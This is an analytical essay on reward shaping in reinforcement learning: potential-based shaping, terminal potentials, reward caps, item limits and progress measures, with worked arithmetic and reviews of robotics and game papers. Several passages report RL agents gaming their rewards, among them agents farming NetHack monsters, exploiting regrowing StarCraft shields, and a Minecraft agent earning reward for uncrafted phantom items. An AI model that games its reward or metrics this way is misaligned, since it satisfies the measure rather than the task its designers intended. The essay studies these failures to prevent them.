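With potential-based shaping, an outcome reward of 1 and a final potential of zero, a successful attempt has a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A failed attempt has a return of −0.9, partly from the drop and partly from small penalties for remaining at 0.3. The expected return from trying is therefore q − 0.9. Waiting forever also has a return of −0.9, because a robot that holds a potential of 0.9 loses (1 − γ) × 0.9 on every step. Trying is better for any q above 0, which is correct for the task as the outcome reward defines it, since a robot that never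 tries gets no outcome reward.

Plain differences make the robot less cautious if it can recover from a failure. Suppose it could climb back from 0.3 to 0.9 in 20 equal steps and try again. With γ = 0.98, it would regain about 0.49 of the 0.6 it lost, and the threshold would fall from 0.857 to about 0.53, even without an outcome reward. With no discounting, it would regain everything, and any chance of success would justify an attempt. The risk of excessive caution is greatest in tasks where a late mistake is permanent, such as assembling fragile parts.

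### The Robo-Dopamine ablation

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, make this argument about real robots. Their system trains robot arms on tasks such as fitting a block onto four pegs, capping a pen and zipping a bag, with a vision-language model that estimates progress from camera images. They derive the sum for plain differences given above and call the result a "semantic trap", in which a robot prefers a safe, nearly complete state to a risky attempt at finishing. Their own reward is

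outcome reward + γΦ(next) − Φ(current),

where Φ is the estimated progress and the outcome reward is 1 once that estimate reaches 0.95.

The derivation is correct, but they overstate the incentive when they write that plain differences encourage the agent to stagnate "rather than completing the task". Under their formula, progress is highest when the task is complete, so a robot that can reliably complete it gets more reward by doing so. The robot would prefer to stagnate only if there were another factor, such as the risk in the example above.

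Tan and colleagues also tested the idea by removing parts of the system (ablation). On three real-world tasks, the full system succeeded in 85.0 percent of trials, compared with 41.3 percent without "policy-invariant shaping". They report that without this shaping, the robots learned to reach "good-enough" states and stalled there.

The drop is large, but neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which reward the robots received instead. It was most likely plain differences, since the paper presents them as the straightforward alternative. Even then, it matters whether the robots kept the outcome reward. In the risk example, that determines whether the threshold is 0.353 or 0.857. If the robots received the progress estimate itself at every step, the replacement was an ordinary proximity reward, which gave them a much stronger reason to loiter. The outcome reward alone would also fit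 the label "without shaping", but it would not explain why robots would prefer nearly complete states.

The ablation is therefore good evidence that the choice of dense reward can ruin a robot's performance, but weaker evidence that a missing γ did so here. To settle the question, a designer could train two sets of robots that differ only in whether the reward includes γ, and record how often each set attempts the last step.

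The guarantee also doesn't protect against errors in the progress model. The model's score determines when the task counts as complete, so the model supplies the outcome reward as well as the shaping. If it gives an unfinished assembly a score of 0.96, the robot's best policy is to produce that unfinished assembly, and potential-based shaping preserves that policy.

### Why the final potential must be zero

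The proof of the theorem let the episode run forever, so that the term γᵀΦ(s_T) faded away. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption in their appendix. Real episodes stop. Grześ works out the result for an episode of N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), but its actions affect where and when the episode ends. Any potential in the last state is therefore an extra reward for ending there.

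Grześ gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. An agent in a neighboring state with zero potential receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use. Grześ also shows that in a simple two-player coordination game, a large potential on the worst final state creates a new equilibrium in which both players go there.

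The remedy is to set the potential of the last state to zero. On the final transition, the agent then receives a shaping reward of −Φ(current state), which removes the potential it has built up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the potential added by the step before. The last state has no next step, so nothing would remove its potential if it were not zero.

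Under this rule, the step onto the goal in the corridor with Φ = 0.5 × (10 − d) gets a shaping reward of −4.5, next to an outcome reward of 10. A designer who sees the −4.5 in a log may think it is a mistake and change it. The rule is also easy to break with a learned potential, because a good progress model gives its highest score to a completed task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the designer must then explicitly set the terminal potential to zero, since learning will not necessarily make it zero.

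Time limits break the guarantee in the same way. Grześ points out that the state the agent is in when time runs out is a final state for that episode. If that state's potential isn't set to zero, the agent is rewarded for being near the goal at the deadline. The potential needs to be zero only when the episode ends there, so the state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this as a potential that depends on time and drops to zero at the last step, whenever that step comes.

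An exception can arise when a learning algorithm treats a time limit as an interruption and adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. If that estimate comes from training on the shaped reward, it already has Φ(s_N) subtracted from it. The last shaping reward should then include γΦ(s_N) as usual, and the two cancel. Setting the potential to zero would introduce the error that the rule is meant to prevent.

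Some researchers keep the final potential on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee of an identical policy in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed. This trade makes sense when successes are rare. If the final potential is zero, all failed episodes from the same start have the same total shaping reward, so an algorithm that compared only totals would learn nothing from them. If the final potential is kept, a failure near the goal scores higher than one far away. The drawback is that an agent may come to prefer a near miss to a risky attempt at the goal.

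### Negative potentials pay for standing still

Using the negative distance to the goal as the potential seems to avoid the problem of final potentials, because the potential at the goal is then zero. Klassen's slides describe experiments from the 1999 paper that used such a potential without discounting. An agent crossed a grid in which each move succeeded 80 percent of the time, and the potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves.

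With discounting, a negative potential rewards the agent for standing still. An agent that stays in the same state receives a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ, or −(1 − γ)Φ, which is positive when Φ is negative. In the corridor with Φ = −0.5 × d, this reward is 0.05 per step at the start and 0.005 beside the goal, so it increases with the agent's distance from the goal.

Round trips can also earn a net shaping reward. Wiewiora writes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit under potential-based shaping, but with discounting this is true only where the potential is zero or positive. In the corridor, stepping from nine squares away to ten and back earns about 0.09. The theorem still holds, because the delay reduces the value of the agent's remaining shaping reward by the same 0.09. As the table showed, the total is 5 for every policy, and only the timing of the reward differs.

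An agent that has just started learning does not know this. At the start of the corridor, a step forward gives it a reward of 0.545, so the shaping still encourages it to move in the right direction. But suppose there were a hole beside the start that ended the episode. The final potential is zero there too, so falling in would give the agent the full 5 at once. Until it had learned that every other route also gives 5, and that one of them leads to a further 10, the hole would look like the best choice by far. In terms of Wiewiora's result, the agent initially estimates the value of every ordinary state as less than zero, which makes any way of ending the episode attractive.

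Adding a constant C to every nonfinal potential changes this without affecting the best policy. The reward on each step before the last changes by −(1 − γ)C. With the positive potential used earlier, the agent loses 0.045 per step while standing beside the goal, and if it falls, it loses whatever it has gained.

Positive potentials have their own drawback when steps are small. A step forward earns a positive reward only if γ times the increase in potential exceeds (1 − γ) times the current potential. If the designer divided the corridor into 1,000 small steps with the same total potential of 5, each step would raise the potential by 0.005. With γ still at 0.99, the agent would receive a negative reward for every step forward after roughly the first tenth of the way. The penalty for moving back would be slightly larger, so moving forward would still be better, but a learner with noisy estimates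 might not detect the difference. Raising γ to suit the shorter steps reduces the problem.

### AtomicRL's rule for the last step

*AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses potential-based shaping for robot tasks with several subtasks, such as clearing a table. The potential starts at zero and combines the number of subtasks completed with the estimated progress on the current one. The shaping reward has the correct form, γΦ(next) − Φ(current), on every step except the last, where it is zero even if the episode ended because of a time limit.

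This sounds like the rule that Grześ recommends, but it has a different effect. Setting the final potential to zero makes the last shaping reward −Φ(current). Setting the last shaping reward to zero skips that repayment. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping then adds up to

γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁) − Φ(s₀),

so the agent keeps the discounted potential of the last state but one. Grześ had once proposed the same rule and withdrew it in the 2017 paper, because it only moves the problem back by one step.

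To get an idea of the size of the effect, suppose the robot at 0.9 in the risk example has 20 steps left before a time limit, γ is 0.98 and success is worth 1. The table shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be better than waiting for the time limit.

| Rule | Trying is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0 |
| Plain differences | 0.35 |
| Potential-based, final potential kept | 0.23 |
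| Potential-based, no shaping on the last transition (AtomicRL's rule) | 0.24 |
| Potential-based, final potential set to zero | 0 |

Keeping the final potential and skipping the last shaping reward are almost equally wrong. Both errors shrink when the deadline is far off, and with 200 steps left both thresholds are below 0.01. The errors matter most for short episodes, high discount factors and agents that are almost out of time.

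As another safeguard, Zhang and colleagues reduce the weight of the shaping reward during training. At a tenth of the original weight, the threshold in the example falls from 0.24 to about 0.04, and at zero weight the agent learns from the outcome reward alone. Their schedule lets the designer keep some shaping at the end, but then some of the bias remains too. Fading the shaping out completely protects against many mistakes in its design, if the agent then trains long enough to unlearn any bad habits.

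Their ablations suggest that the shaping helped a little. Starting from a deliberately weak policy on ten long simulated tasks, a standard learning algorithm reached a success rate of 78.2 percent with the outcome reward alone and 81.8 percent with constant shaping. With their own method of assigning credit between subtasks, the success rate was 87.8 percent with the outcome reward alone, 89.0 percent with constant shaping, and 89.6 percent when the shaping was reduced over time. At 50 trials per task, that last improvement is three more successes out of 500. No experiment set the final potential to zero, so the results don't show whether the rule for the last step did any harm.

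### Whether the correct form helps in practice

The theorem guarantees that shaping will not change the best policy, but it does not cover how fast an agent will find it. In their 1999 experiments on small grids, Ng, Harada and Russell found that shaping substantially reduced learning time. Results on robots are more mixed. In simulation, Tan and colleagues compared their full system with one that used only an outcome reward. Final success rates were almost the same, at 81.0 and 79.9 percent, but the shaped system needed 395 episodes instead of 560 to reach 80 percent of its final level. One would expect this pattern from the theorem. On eight real-world tasks, the saving in episodes was smaller (150 against 183), but the difference in final success was much larger (95.2 against 68.0 percent). When training time is limited, two rewards with the same best policy can still produce robots with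 very different success rates.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds, with baseline rewards for following the commands and moving smoothly. They then added three shaping terms, for keeping the body upright, keeping it at a height of 0.6 m and keeping the legs symmetrical. One version gave these terms directly as reward at every step, and another used them as potentials. They trained both versions and the baseline ten times each.

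The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher baseline reward. Its results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline alone. The clearest benefit was that its weights needed less careful tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based version changed little. With large weights on the direct terms, the robot satisfied those terms at the expense of running well. Direct shaping held the body at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the specified 0.6 m, while the potential-based robot settled at 0.639 m. The designers had picked 0.6 m by hand, so there was no particular reason for the robot to stick to it.

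However, the shaping that Jeon and colleagues tested was not strictly potential-based. They found that including the discount factor could make learning unstable, so they kept γ at 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm but set it to 1 in the shaping term, which made that term the plain difference in potential. They knew this gave up the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and reported that training became much faster and more stable.

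The problem with small steps may explain why. The robot chose an action 100 times a second. If a potential rose steadily from 0.5 to 1 over one second, each step would add 0.005, and with γ = 0.99 the correctly discounted shaping reward would be negative throughout. Jeon and colleagues cite Grześ and Kudenko, who had found that the discount factor can change the sign of the shaping reward.

This seems to contradict Robo-Dopamine, where plain differences are the error to avoid, but the leftover proximity reward competes with different things in the two tasks. For the humanoid, plain differences leave a reward of (1 − γ)Φ per step, a hundredth of what the direct version gives for the same posture. The robot gets its main reward for running continuously, and it has no risky last step to avoid. In the assembly tasks, the main reward is a single reward of 1, and the potential is almost as large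 just before completion. A designer can therefore reasonably drop the γ in a continuing task if this makes learning more stable. In a task that ends with a difficult step, dropping it requires an outcome reward several times larger than the whole range of the potential.

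## Capping the total and letting the agent see what is left

The signed and best-so-far formulas limit the total shaping reward because their per-step rewards telescope. A designer can also cap the total directly, by adding up the shaping reward the agent has received and giving no more once it reaches a chosen amount. This works with any shaping reward, even one for standing beside the goal. The designer then has to choose the size of the cap and whether the agent can observe how much of it is left.

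### Kinds of cap

The simplest cap limits the total shaping reward an agent can receive in an episode. The environment keeps a running total and gives no more shaping reward once the total reaches the cap. The designer has to decide how much exploitation is tolerable, but doesn't need to know how the agent might exploit the reward.

Another kind of cap gives one reward per place or milestone. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a benchmark where a simulated humanoid has to put a ladder under a lamp, climb it, replace the bulb and throw the old one away. The robot gets a bonus of 5 on the first step that the new bulb is in its socket, and nothing for keeping it there. The bulb stays in place once inserted, so a bonus on every step would reward the robot for not finishing. At 50 steps a second, 20 seconds of delay would add 5,000 to its reward, while a perfect run under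 the actual rules earns at most 55.

Rewarding each object only once fails when the supply of new objects is endless. The rule would have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, since the same three targets kept reappearing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters. The rule would not have helped there, because each monster was new. A cap, such as a maximum number of rewarded kills per level, would work in this case.

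Quantity limits depend on counting the right thing. Dharna and colleagues also report an example from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in StarCraft II. Its designers rewarded agents for reducing enemies' hit points or shields, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again. Capping the reward for each enemy at its starting hit points and shields would have made this tactic worthless, and so would a signed reward that subtracted the regrowth.

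The designer can also fix the total progress reward in advance and spread it over the route. *LEAP* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to navigate, divides each step's progress by the length of the route from a standard starting point. A successful run therefore earns at most 1 in progress reward, however long the route is, and another 1 for arriving. Bushuyeu and colleagues divide by the distance at the start of each episode, so arriving earns the full sum from any starting point and a lucky layout doesn't raise the score. However, a robot that starts very close to its target gets a large reward for each centimeter of measured progress, even when that progress is only sensor noise.

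### Limits on single steps or single terms

Many learning systems clip the reward at each step to keep their updates stable, but this does not limit the total. With γ = 0.99, a clip of 1 still allows a return of 100. In the corridor, where the proximity reward is 0.2, a clip of 1 would leave the shaping reward unchanged and cut the outcome reward from 10 to 1. Lingering would still be worth 20, so the clip would make the problem worse.

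Clipping can also make a signed progress reward exploitable. Suppose the corridor had a slide that carried the agent back three squares in one step. At 0.5 per square, the reward for that step should be −1.5. Clipping rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5 changes it to −0.5, but the agent still receives the full 1.5 for walking back, so it gains 1 on each lap. Bushuyeu and colleagues avoid this by limiting the potential instead of the reward. They keep their measure of progress between 0 and 1 and use the change in that measure as the robot's reward, so the rewards still cancel over a round trip.

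Capping one reward term leaves the others uncapped. In a separate climbing task, Bushuyeu and colleagues use a best-so-far reward for each new maximum height, but they also reward the robot on every step for keeping its hands and feet on the ladder. The weights are 500 per meter of height, 500 for success and 0.25 per step for contact with all four limbs. The climb raises the pelvis by about a meter, so without discounting, height and success together come to roughly 1,015, while clinging to the ladder for the full 6,000 steps comes to 1,500. Discounting at γ = 0.99 makes finishing the better choice, because the contact reward is then worth at most 25 in total and a robot that can finish loses 5 for each step of delay. With a discount factor very close to 1, the contact reward would need its own cap.

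### How large a budget should be

Put the agent on the square beside the goal with a budget of 2 for the proximity reward of 0.2. Each wait earns 0.2 and costs 0.1, because it delays the outcome reward by a step. The agent gains by waiting as long as the budget lasts, which is ten steps. After that a wait only costs it reward, so it finishes. Its return is about 10.96, against 10 for finishing at once. (An agent that walks there from the start receives its first payment on arrival and therefore waits nine steps.)

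The cap makes the agent's delay short instead of endless. The loitering condition implies that whether the agent waits at all depends on the size of each shaping reward. The table varies that size while keeping the total capped at 2.

| Payment per step | Steps the agent waits | Return from the square beside the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 | 11.79 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 11.58 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 10.96 |
| 0.11 | 18 | 10.17 |
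| 0.10 | 0 (waiting and finishing tie) | 10.00 |

Shrinking the bonus lengthens the delay, until the bonus falls to 0.1 and the agent no longer has a reason to wait. A designer who halves the bonus to stop the agent from waiting may therefore make it wait twice as long. If the cap allows several bonuses, it limits the delay, but only a bonus of 0.1 or less removes it.

Without discounting or a step penalty, waiting doesn't lower the agent's return, so the agent collects the whole budget however small the shaping rewards are, for a return of 12. After that it still has no reason to hurry, since finishing now and finishing a thousand steps later both give 12. A step penalty gives it a reason. If the penalty is smaller than the shaping reward for a step, the agent waits until the budget runs out and then goes straight to the goal, but if the penalty is larger, the agent doesn't wait.

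A cap also helps when the last step is risky. Once the budget is empty, waiting earns nothing, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile, even if failure ends the episode. A small chance is no longer enough if failure carries its own penalty. In *LEAP*, the penalty for a fall is 2.5, more than the 2 that a perfect run can earn. If we ignore discounting and the time penalty, a robot just short of the goal should attempt the last stretch only if its chance of success is above about 71 percent. The time penalty of 0.002 per step lowers this threshold to about 43 percent with 500 steps left, because standing still is also penalized.

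Sometimes the agent has to choose between the shaping reward and the goal. Suppose it has time either to collect a budget of 2 in a side room or to try for a goal worth 10. Trying for the goal is better only if the agent would succeed more than a fifth of the time, and early in training it may not. In such cases, the budget should be smaller than the outcome reward multiplied by the lowest success rate at which the agent should still try. Andre and Teller's limit for their soccer players, a thousandth of a goal, is low enough for any team that scores more than once in a thousand attempts.

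### What the agent keeps after a failure

Under a budget or a best-so-far rule, the agent keeps the reward it has earned even if it later loses ground. For this reason, Bushuyeu and colleagues chose signed progress for carrying the bulb. They argue that under a best-so-far rule, the robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it, and keep nearly all the reward. They accept best-so-far rewards for the climb because a fall ends the episode and has a separate penalty.

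The argument is weaker than it looks, because the signed rule allows much the same thing. The reward depends on the distance between the bulb and the crate, and a bulb lying on the floor beside the crate is still close to it. The two rules differ only if the bulb ends up farther away than its closest point, for instance by rolling. The main protection against dropping the bulb is that a drop incurs a penalty and ends the episode, so the robot loses the bonuses of 5 for disposal and 10 for completing the whole task. Setting the final potential to zero would also take back the progress reward. Bushuyeu and colleagues did not train any of their released baselines on these rewards, so how a learner would respond is unknown.

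### One payment per street panorama

The street-navigation agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* shows how much a rule of one payment per place can still allow. At a distance of d meters, with 100 counting as arrival, its early reward is

max(0, min(1, (200 − d)/100)) × goal reward.

The designers gave the agent the reward only once per panorama, and only for getting closer to the goal, to keep it from "harvesting early rewards around the goal" instead of going directly there.

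Each early reward is smaller than the goal reward, but together they exceed it. Panoramas are about 10 meters apart, so an agent heading straight for the goal passes through nine of them between 200 and 100 meters away. It collects 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 of the goal reward, for a total of 4.5 times the goal reward. If it approaches at a slant, so that each panorama brings it only 5 meters closer, it passes through 19 and collects 9.5 times the goal reward. With a suitable street layout, a longer path could therefore have a much larger advantage than the slight one the paper acknowledges. An agent could also collect more by walking back out and returning along a different street, where the panoramas are new. Dividing the early rewards by ten would have kept the total below the goal reward on both the straight and the slanted path.

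A per-step clip may have added to the problem. The learning algorithm clipped rewards at 1, but each goal must have been worth far more than that, because agents earned hundreds of points in goal rewards per 1,000-step episode. If the clip applied to rewards on that scale, it cut both the goal reward and almost every early shaping reward to 1 before the agent learned from them.

In practice, the agents seem to have headed for their goals. The number of steps they took grew in proportion to the straight-line distance, although a detour of ten or twenty steps at the end would hardly show in this comparison. A wide zone of early rewards made learning much easier, but an agent could then find the goal by following the rising rewards without learning to read the description of the goal's location. The designers therefore kept the zone small and relied mainly on a curriculum, which started with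 goals within 500 meters and gradually moved them farther away.

### Item limits in Minecraft

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) applies quantity limits to a much longer task. An agent first learned from videos of people playing Minecraft, then learned by reinforcement to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of simpler items, from logs to iron tools. The designers worked backward from the pickaxe, estimated how many of each item a human player might gather, and rewarded the agent for each item only up to that number. The table gives some of the limits.

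| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Most the agent can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

The designers gave each item a base reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on how late in the chain it usually comes, and divided it by the number of that item that could earn a reward. Otherwise, they explain, the agent might concentrate on planks, which could be rewarded 20 times, and neglect the crafting table, which could be rewarded only once. They left diamonds and diamond pickaxes unlimited so that the agent would keep getting them after the first.

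All the limited items together can earn 24, compared with 16 for three diamonds and the first pickaxe. Collecting the limited items seldom competes with the goal, because the agent needs most of them to make the pickaxe. If it did compete, 24 would be far too much by the sizing rule for competing rewards. The intermediate rewards also have to be large because of the discount. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and at the γ of 0.999 used here, a reward 10,000 steps away keeps less than a hundredth of a percent of its value.

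Without a limit on log rewards, an agent that could gather a log every 100 steps would have future log rewards worth about 1.19 under the same discount, more than twice the present value of an iron pickaxe 2,000 steps away (0.54). With the limit, it can earn at most 1 from logs in the whole episode, and after the eighth log it must do something else to earn more reward.

The limits do not put the agent's work in a sensible order. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs for the next tool. They also do not ensure that the agent has actually made an item. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent found it could make an item appear without crafting it by selecting a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The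 researchers suspected that this was the main reason one version of the agent never learned even the steps leading to a pickaxe. A quantity limit restricted how often the agent could be rewarded for each phantom item, but by then the phantom item had already taken the place of the real one.

A limit must also work when the agent loses items. In this version of Minecraft, an agent that dies drops everything and continues the same episode. If the limit applied to the number of items held, the agent could earn the reward again by picking them back up, so the count should cover everything gathered since the start of the episode.

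### Two-Bridge, a bounded reward without a cap

*Scaling Strategy, Not Compute* (Panda, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes the Two-Bridge Map Suite, a StarCraft II benchmark whose rewards are bounded without an explicit cap. The agent commands five soldiers on a map divided by a cliff with two bridges. It has 600 steps to win by either reaching an unguarded beacon or killing all the enemy soldiers.

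Two signed progress terms reward the agent for reducing its soldiers' average distance to the beacon and to the center of the enemy group. The agent also gets 0.05 for each hit point of damage it inflicts, loses 0.05 for each one it suffers, and gains 1 for each kill. At the end it receives +25 for reaching the beacon, +10 for winning the fight, −10 for losing all its soldiers or −15 for running out of time. Neither this reward nor the earlier versions in the appendices includes a cap on total shaping. The distance terms telescope, and the soldiers have 45 hit points each, no shields and no reinforcements, so total damage and kills are limited even without a cap.

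The beacon's larger reward of 25 is meant to balance the richer shaping for combat, and with five enemies it nearly does. Killing all five without taking damage earns 11.25 for damage, 5 for kills and 10 for the win, a total of 26.25. The total is 19.75 with three enemies and 36 with eight, so the balance depends on the number of enemies. The agent can also kill four of five enemies and then go to the beacon, which earns 13 from combat shaping and 25 from the beacon, or 38 before discounting and the distance terms. That is more than either objective earns alone, although the benchmark is designed to test how agents choose between them.

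The trained agents were far from such refinements. Most of their failures were timeouts, and they rarely won a fight even when they outnumbered the enemy. In one early trial, the agent crossed the nearest bridge, went to the right-hand edge of the map and stayed there. A cap would not have helped with this apparent loitering, because the signed terms give no reward for standing still.

The arithmetic of the timeout penalty suggests one reason for the idling. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 15 that arrives after 600 steps is worth only 0.04 at the start, whereas a lost fight costs 10 much sooner. An agent that hasn't yet discovered the beacon and usually loses its fights does better by doing nothing. Raising the timeout penalty from 10 to 15, as Panda and colleagues did after the first trials, hardly changes this. Spreading the same 15 over the episode as a step cost of 0.025 would make it worth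 about 2.5 at the start. (A step cost would also make losing quickly less unattractive, so it would need testing.)

The two distance terms may add to the indecision, even though each is bounded and sensible on its own. If they have equal weight and the soldiers stand between the beacon and the enemy, each step toward one is a step away from the other, so the rewards cancel and can leave the agent without guidance.

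In the first trials, agents mostly moved one soldier at a time and turned to the next only when the first had died. The navigation reward depended on the position of a single leading soldier, so moving the others earned nothing. Panda and colleagues later based the reward on the average distance instead. They also changed what the agents could see and do, and found that some of the intermediate trials had leaked the enemy's position, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the new reward.

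### When the reward depends on the past

Most learning algorithms assume that the current state and action are enough to predict the reward. A cap breaks this assumption if the state leaves out what the agent has already received. In the corridor, waiting beside the goal earns 0.2 the first ten times and nothing afterward, although the agent is always on the same square. Best-so-far rewards also break the assumption if the state leaves out the agent's record, because the same step forward earns a reward only when it sets a new one.

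An agent that sees only its position must give every visit to the square the same value. Suppose it has never reached the goal and spends 100 steps on the last square in each episode. It receives ten rewards of 0.2, an average of 0.02 per step, so a standard one-step learning rule would value waiting there at 0.02/(1 − γ), or 2. This is about right at the beginning, when the ten rewards still to come are worth 1.91. Once the budget is empty, the true value is zero, but the agent still estimates 2, so it continues to prefer waiting to the untried step onto the goal, which the cap was supposed to prevent. An agent that could see the remaining budget would learn that waiting is worthless once the budget is empty.

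The simplest remedy is to add the missing quantity to the agent's inputs, as Petrenko and colleagues did with the closest distances for their robot hands. A budget requires only one number. Item limits require a count for each item, and rewarding each place only once requires a record of every place visited, which may be too large to be practical.

A network with memory can recover some of this information. The street-navigation agent has such a network and also receives its last reward as an input, so it can in principle remember which panoramas have given it a reward. The Minecraft agent receives only the game's screen as input. The item bar at the bottom shows part of what it is carrying, but an agent that has turned its logs into planks can't tell from the screen how many logs it has gathered.

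Extra inputs can be awkward after training, when there is no shaping reward and no budget to observe. Many algorithms train a separate network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state, and discard it after training. The designer can give the remaining budget to the critic alone, so that the value estimates are correct and the finished policy doesn't depend on an input that no longer exists. Bushuyeu and colleagues provide a similar split, in which the critic can use exact simulator data that a physical robot would not have. A policy that doesn't observe the budget can't change its behavior when the budget runs out, so it can't learn to wait exactly ten steps and then finish, but most designers don't need it to do that.

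### The common form of caps and best-so-far rewards

Caps and best-so-far rewards can both be written as increases in a running total that never falls and has an upper limit. Call the total after step t Cₜ. The shaping reward for that step is then

Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁.

For a budget B, let pᵢ be the payment, never negative, that the uncapped rule would give at step i. The running total is Cₜ = min(B, p₁ + … + pₜ). For a best-so-far reward, it is Cₜ = k(d₀ − mₜ), where mₜ is the closest distance so far. The other forms follow the same pattern:

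| Rule | Running total | Upper limit | What the agent must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per episode | Payments so far, up to B | B | Remaining budget |
| One payment per place | Sum of the payments for places visited | Sum over all places | Which places have paid |
| Quantity limit | For each item, its reward times the number gathered, up to the limit | Sum of each reward times its limit | Number of each item gathered |
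| Best-so-far | k × (starting distance − closest distance) | k × starting distance | Starting and closest distance |

If the state includes the running total, then C depends only on the state, which makes it a potential. The rewards are plain differences in this potential, without the discount factor, so their discounted sum equals that of potential-based shaping plus a small reward of (1 − γ)Cₜ on every step. This extra reward makes the agent wait ten steps in the corridor, because it gains by filling up the total before it finishes.

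The same correction works here. The designer can replace the reward with γCₜ − Cₜ₋₁ and count the total as zero when the episode ends. The shaping then adds up to zero for every run that starts with an empty total. In the corridor, finishing at once is worth 10 and waiting ten steps first is worth 9.04, so the agent no longer gains by waiting. But an agent that has reached the cap loses 0.02 on each further step and the full 2 when it reaches the goal. If a ten-step delay does no harm, the uncorrected cap may be easier to learn from.

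With the corrected form, the invariance theorem applies to the enlarged state, which includes the running total. Even if the agent could not see the total, the ranking of policies would stay the same, because the shaping rewards cancel within each run. But the individual shaping rewards would still be unpredictable to the agent, and its value estimates would be wrong in the same way as before. The agent, or at least its critic, therefore still needs to see the running total.

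## Choosing how to measure progress

Progress rewards and capped rewards both depend on a measure of how close the agent is to finishing. In the corridor, distance to the goal was a perfect measure, because walking toward the goal was the only way to reach it. Most tasks have obstacles, and a poor measure can lead the agent into a dead end even if the reward formula is correct.

### Four measures and a wall

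Suppose a robot starts 6 meters from its goal, with a long wall halfway between them. The only doorway is 4 meters to one side of the straight line from the robot to the goal. The shortest route runs 5 meters diagonally to the doorway, then another 5 meters to the goal.

The designer could measure progress by straight-line distance or by path length (also called geodesic distance), the length of the shortest route around the obstacles. The designer could also use route completion, the share of a planned route that the robot has covered, or count completed subtasks, which here are reaching the doorway and reaching the goal.

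| Robot's position | Straight-line distance | Path length left | Route completed | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 m | 10 m | 0% | 0 of 2 |
| Against the wall, opposite the goal | 3 m | 9 m | 18% or 82% | 0 of 2 |
| In the doorway | 5 m | 5 m | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Goal | 0 m | 0 m | 100% | 2 of 2 |

With a signed progress reward of 1 per meter of straight-line distance, the robot earns 3 for walking up to the wall but only 1 for reaching the doorway, so it loses 2 by going from the wall to the doorway. A best-so-far reward removes that loss, but the robot earns nothing for the 4 meters from the wall to the doorway or the next 2 meters beyond it. With a capped proximity reward, the robot could collect its whole budget at the wall. If the signed reward uses path length instead, the robot earns 1 for reaching the wall and 5 for reaching the doorway, so it gains 4 by moving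 from the wall to the doorway.

Computing path length requires a map. In a simulator the designer has one, and the trained robot can operate without it because the reward is used only during training.

Route completion can also reward progress the robot hasn't made if the program simply looks for the point on the route nearest to the robot. A robot at the wall is 2.4 meters from both halves of the route, so the program could place it either 1.8 or 8.2 meters along. A small sensor error could then earn it most of the reward for a doorway it never went through. The designer can prevent this by having the program search only near the previous match, so that the robot has to pass the points in order.

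Counting subtasks avoids both problems but gives the agent no guidance within each one, so a designer can combine the count with a distance. Straight-line distance works well within each subtask here because there are no obstacles between the start and the doorway or between the doorway and the goal.

Sometimes no measure of distance is enough to track progress. An underpowered car has to back away from a hilltop before it can climb it, and a progress reward based on even the exact road distance to the top would penalize that retreat.

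### How a distance reward traps a learner

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) tested distance rewards on tasks of this kind. Agents received a reward only at the end of each episode, which was 1 if they reached the goal and minus the remaining distance if they didn't. In a failed episode, undiscounted signed progress rewards add up to that final reward plus the starting distance.

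In one task, the agent had 50 steps to cross a two-dimensional maze, knowing only its own coordinates and those of the goal. In all five training runs with the distance reward, it learned to follow a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze also failed, blocked by the wall between the two arms of the U. In both mazes, reaching the goal would have earned the agent more than stopping at the wall, but the agents were stuck at a local optimum, where small changes to their behavior only lowered the reward.

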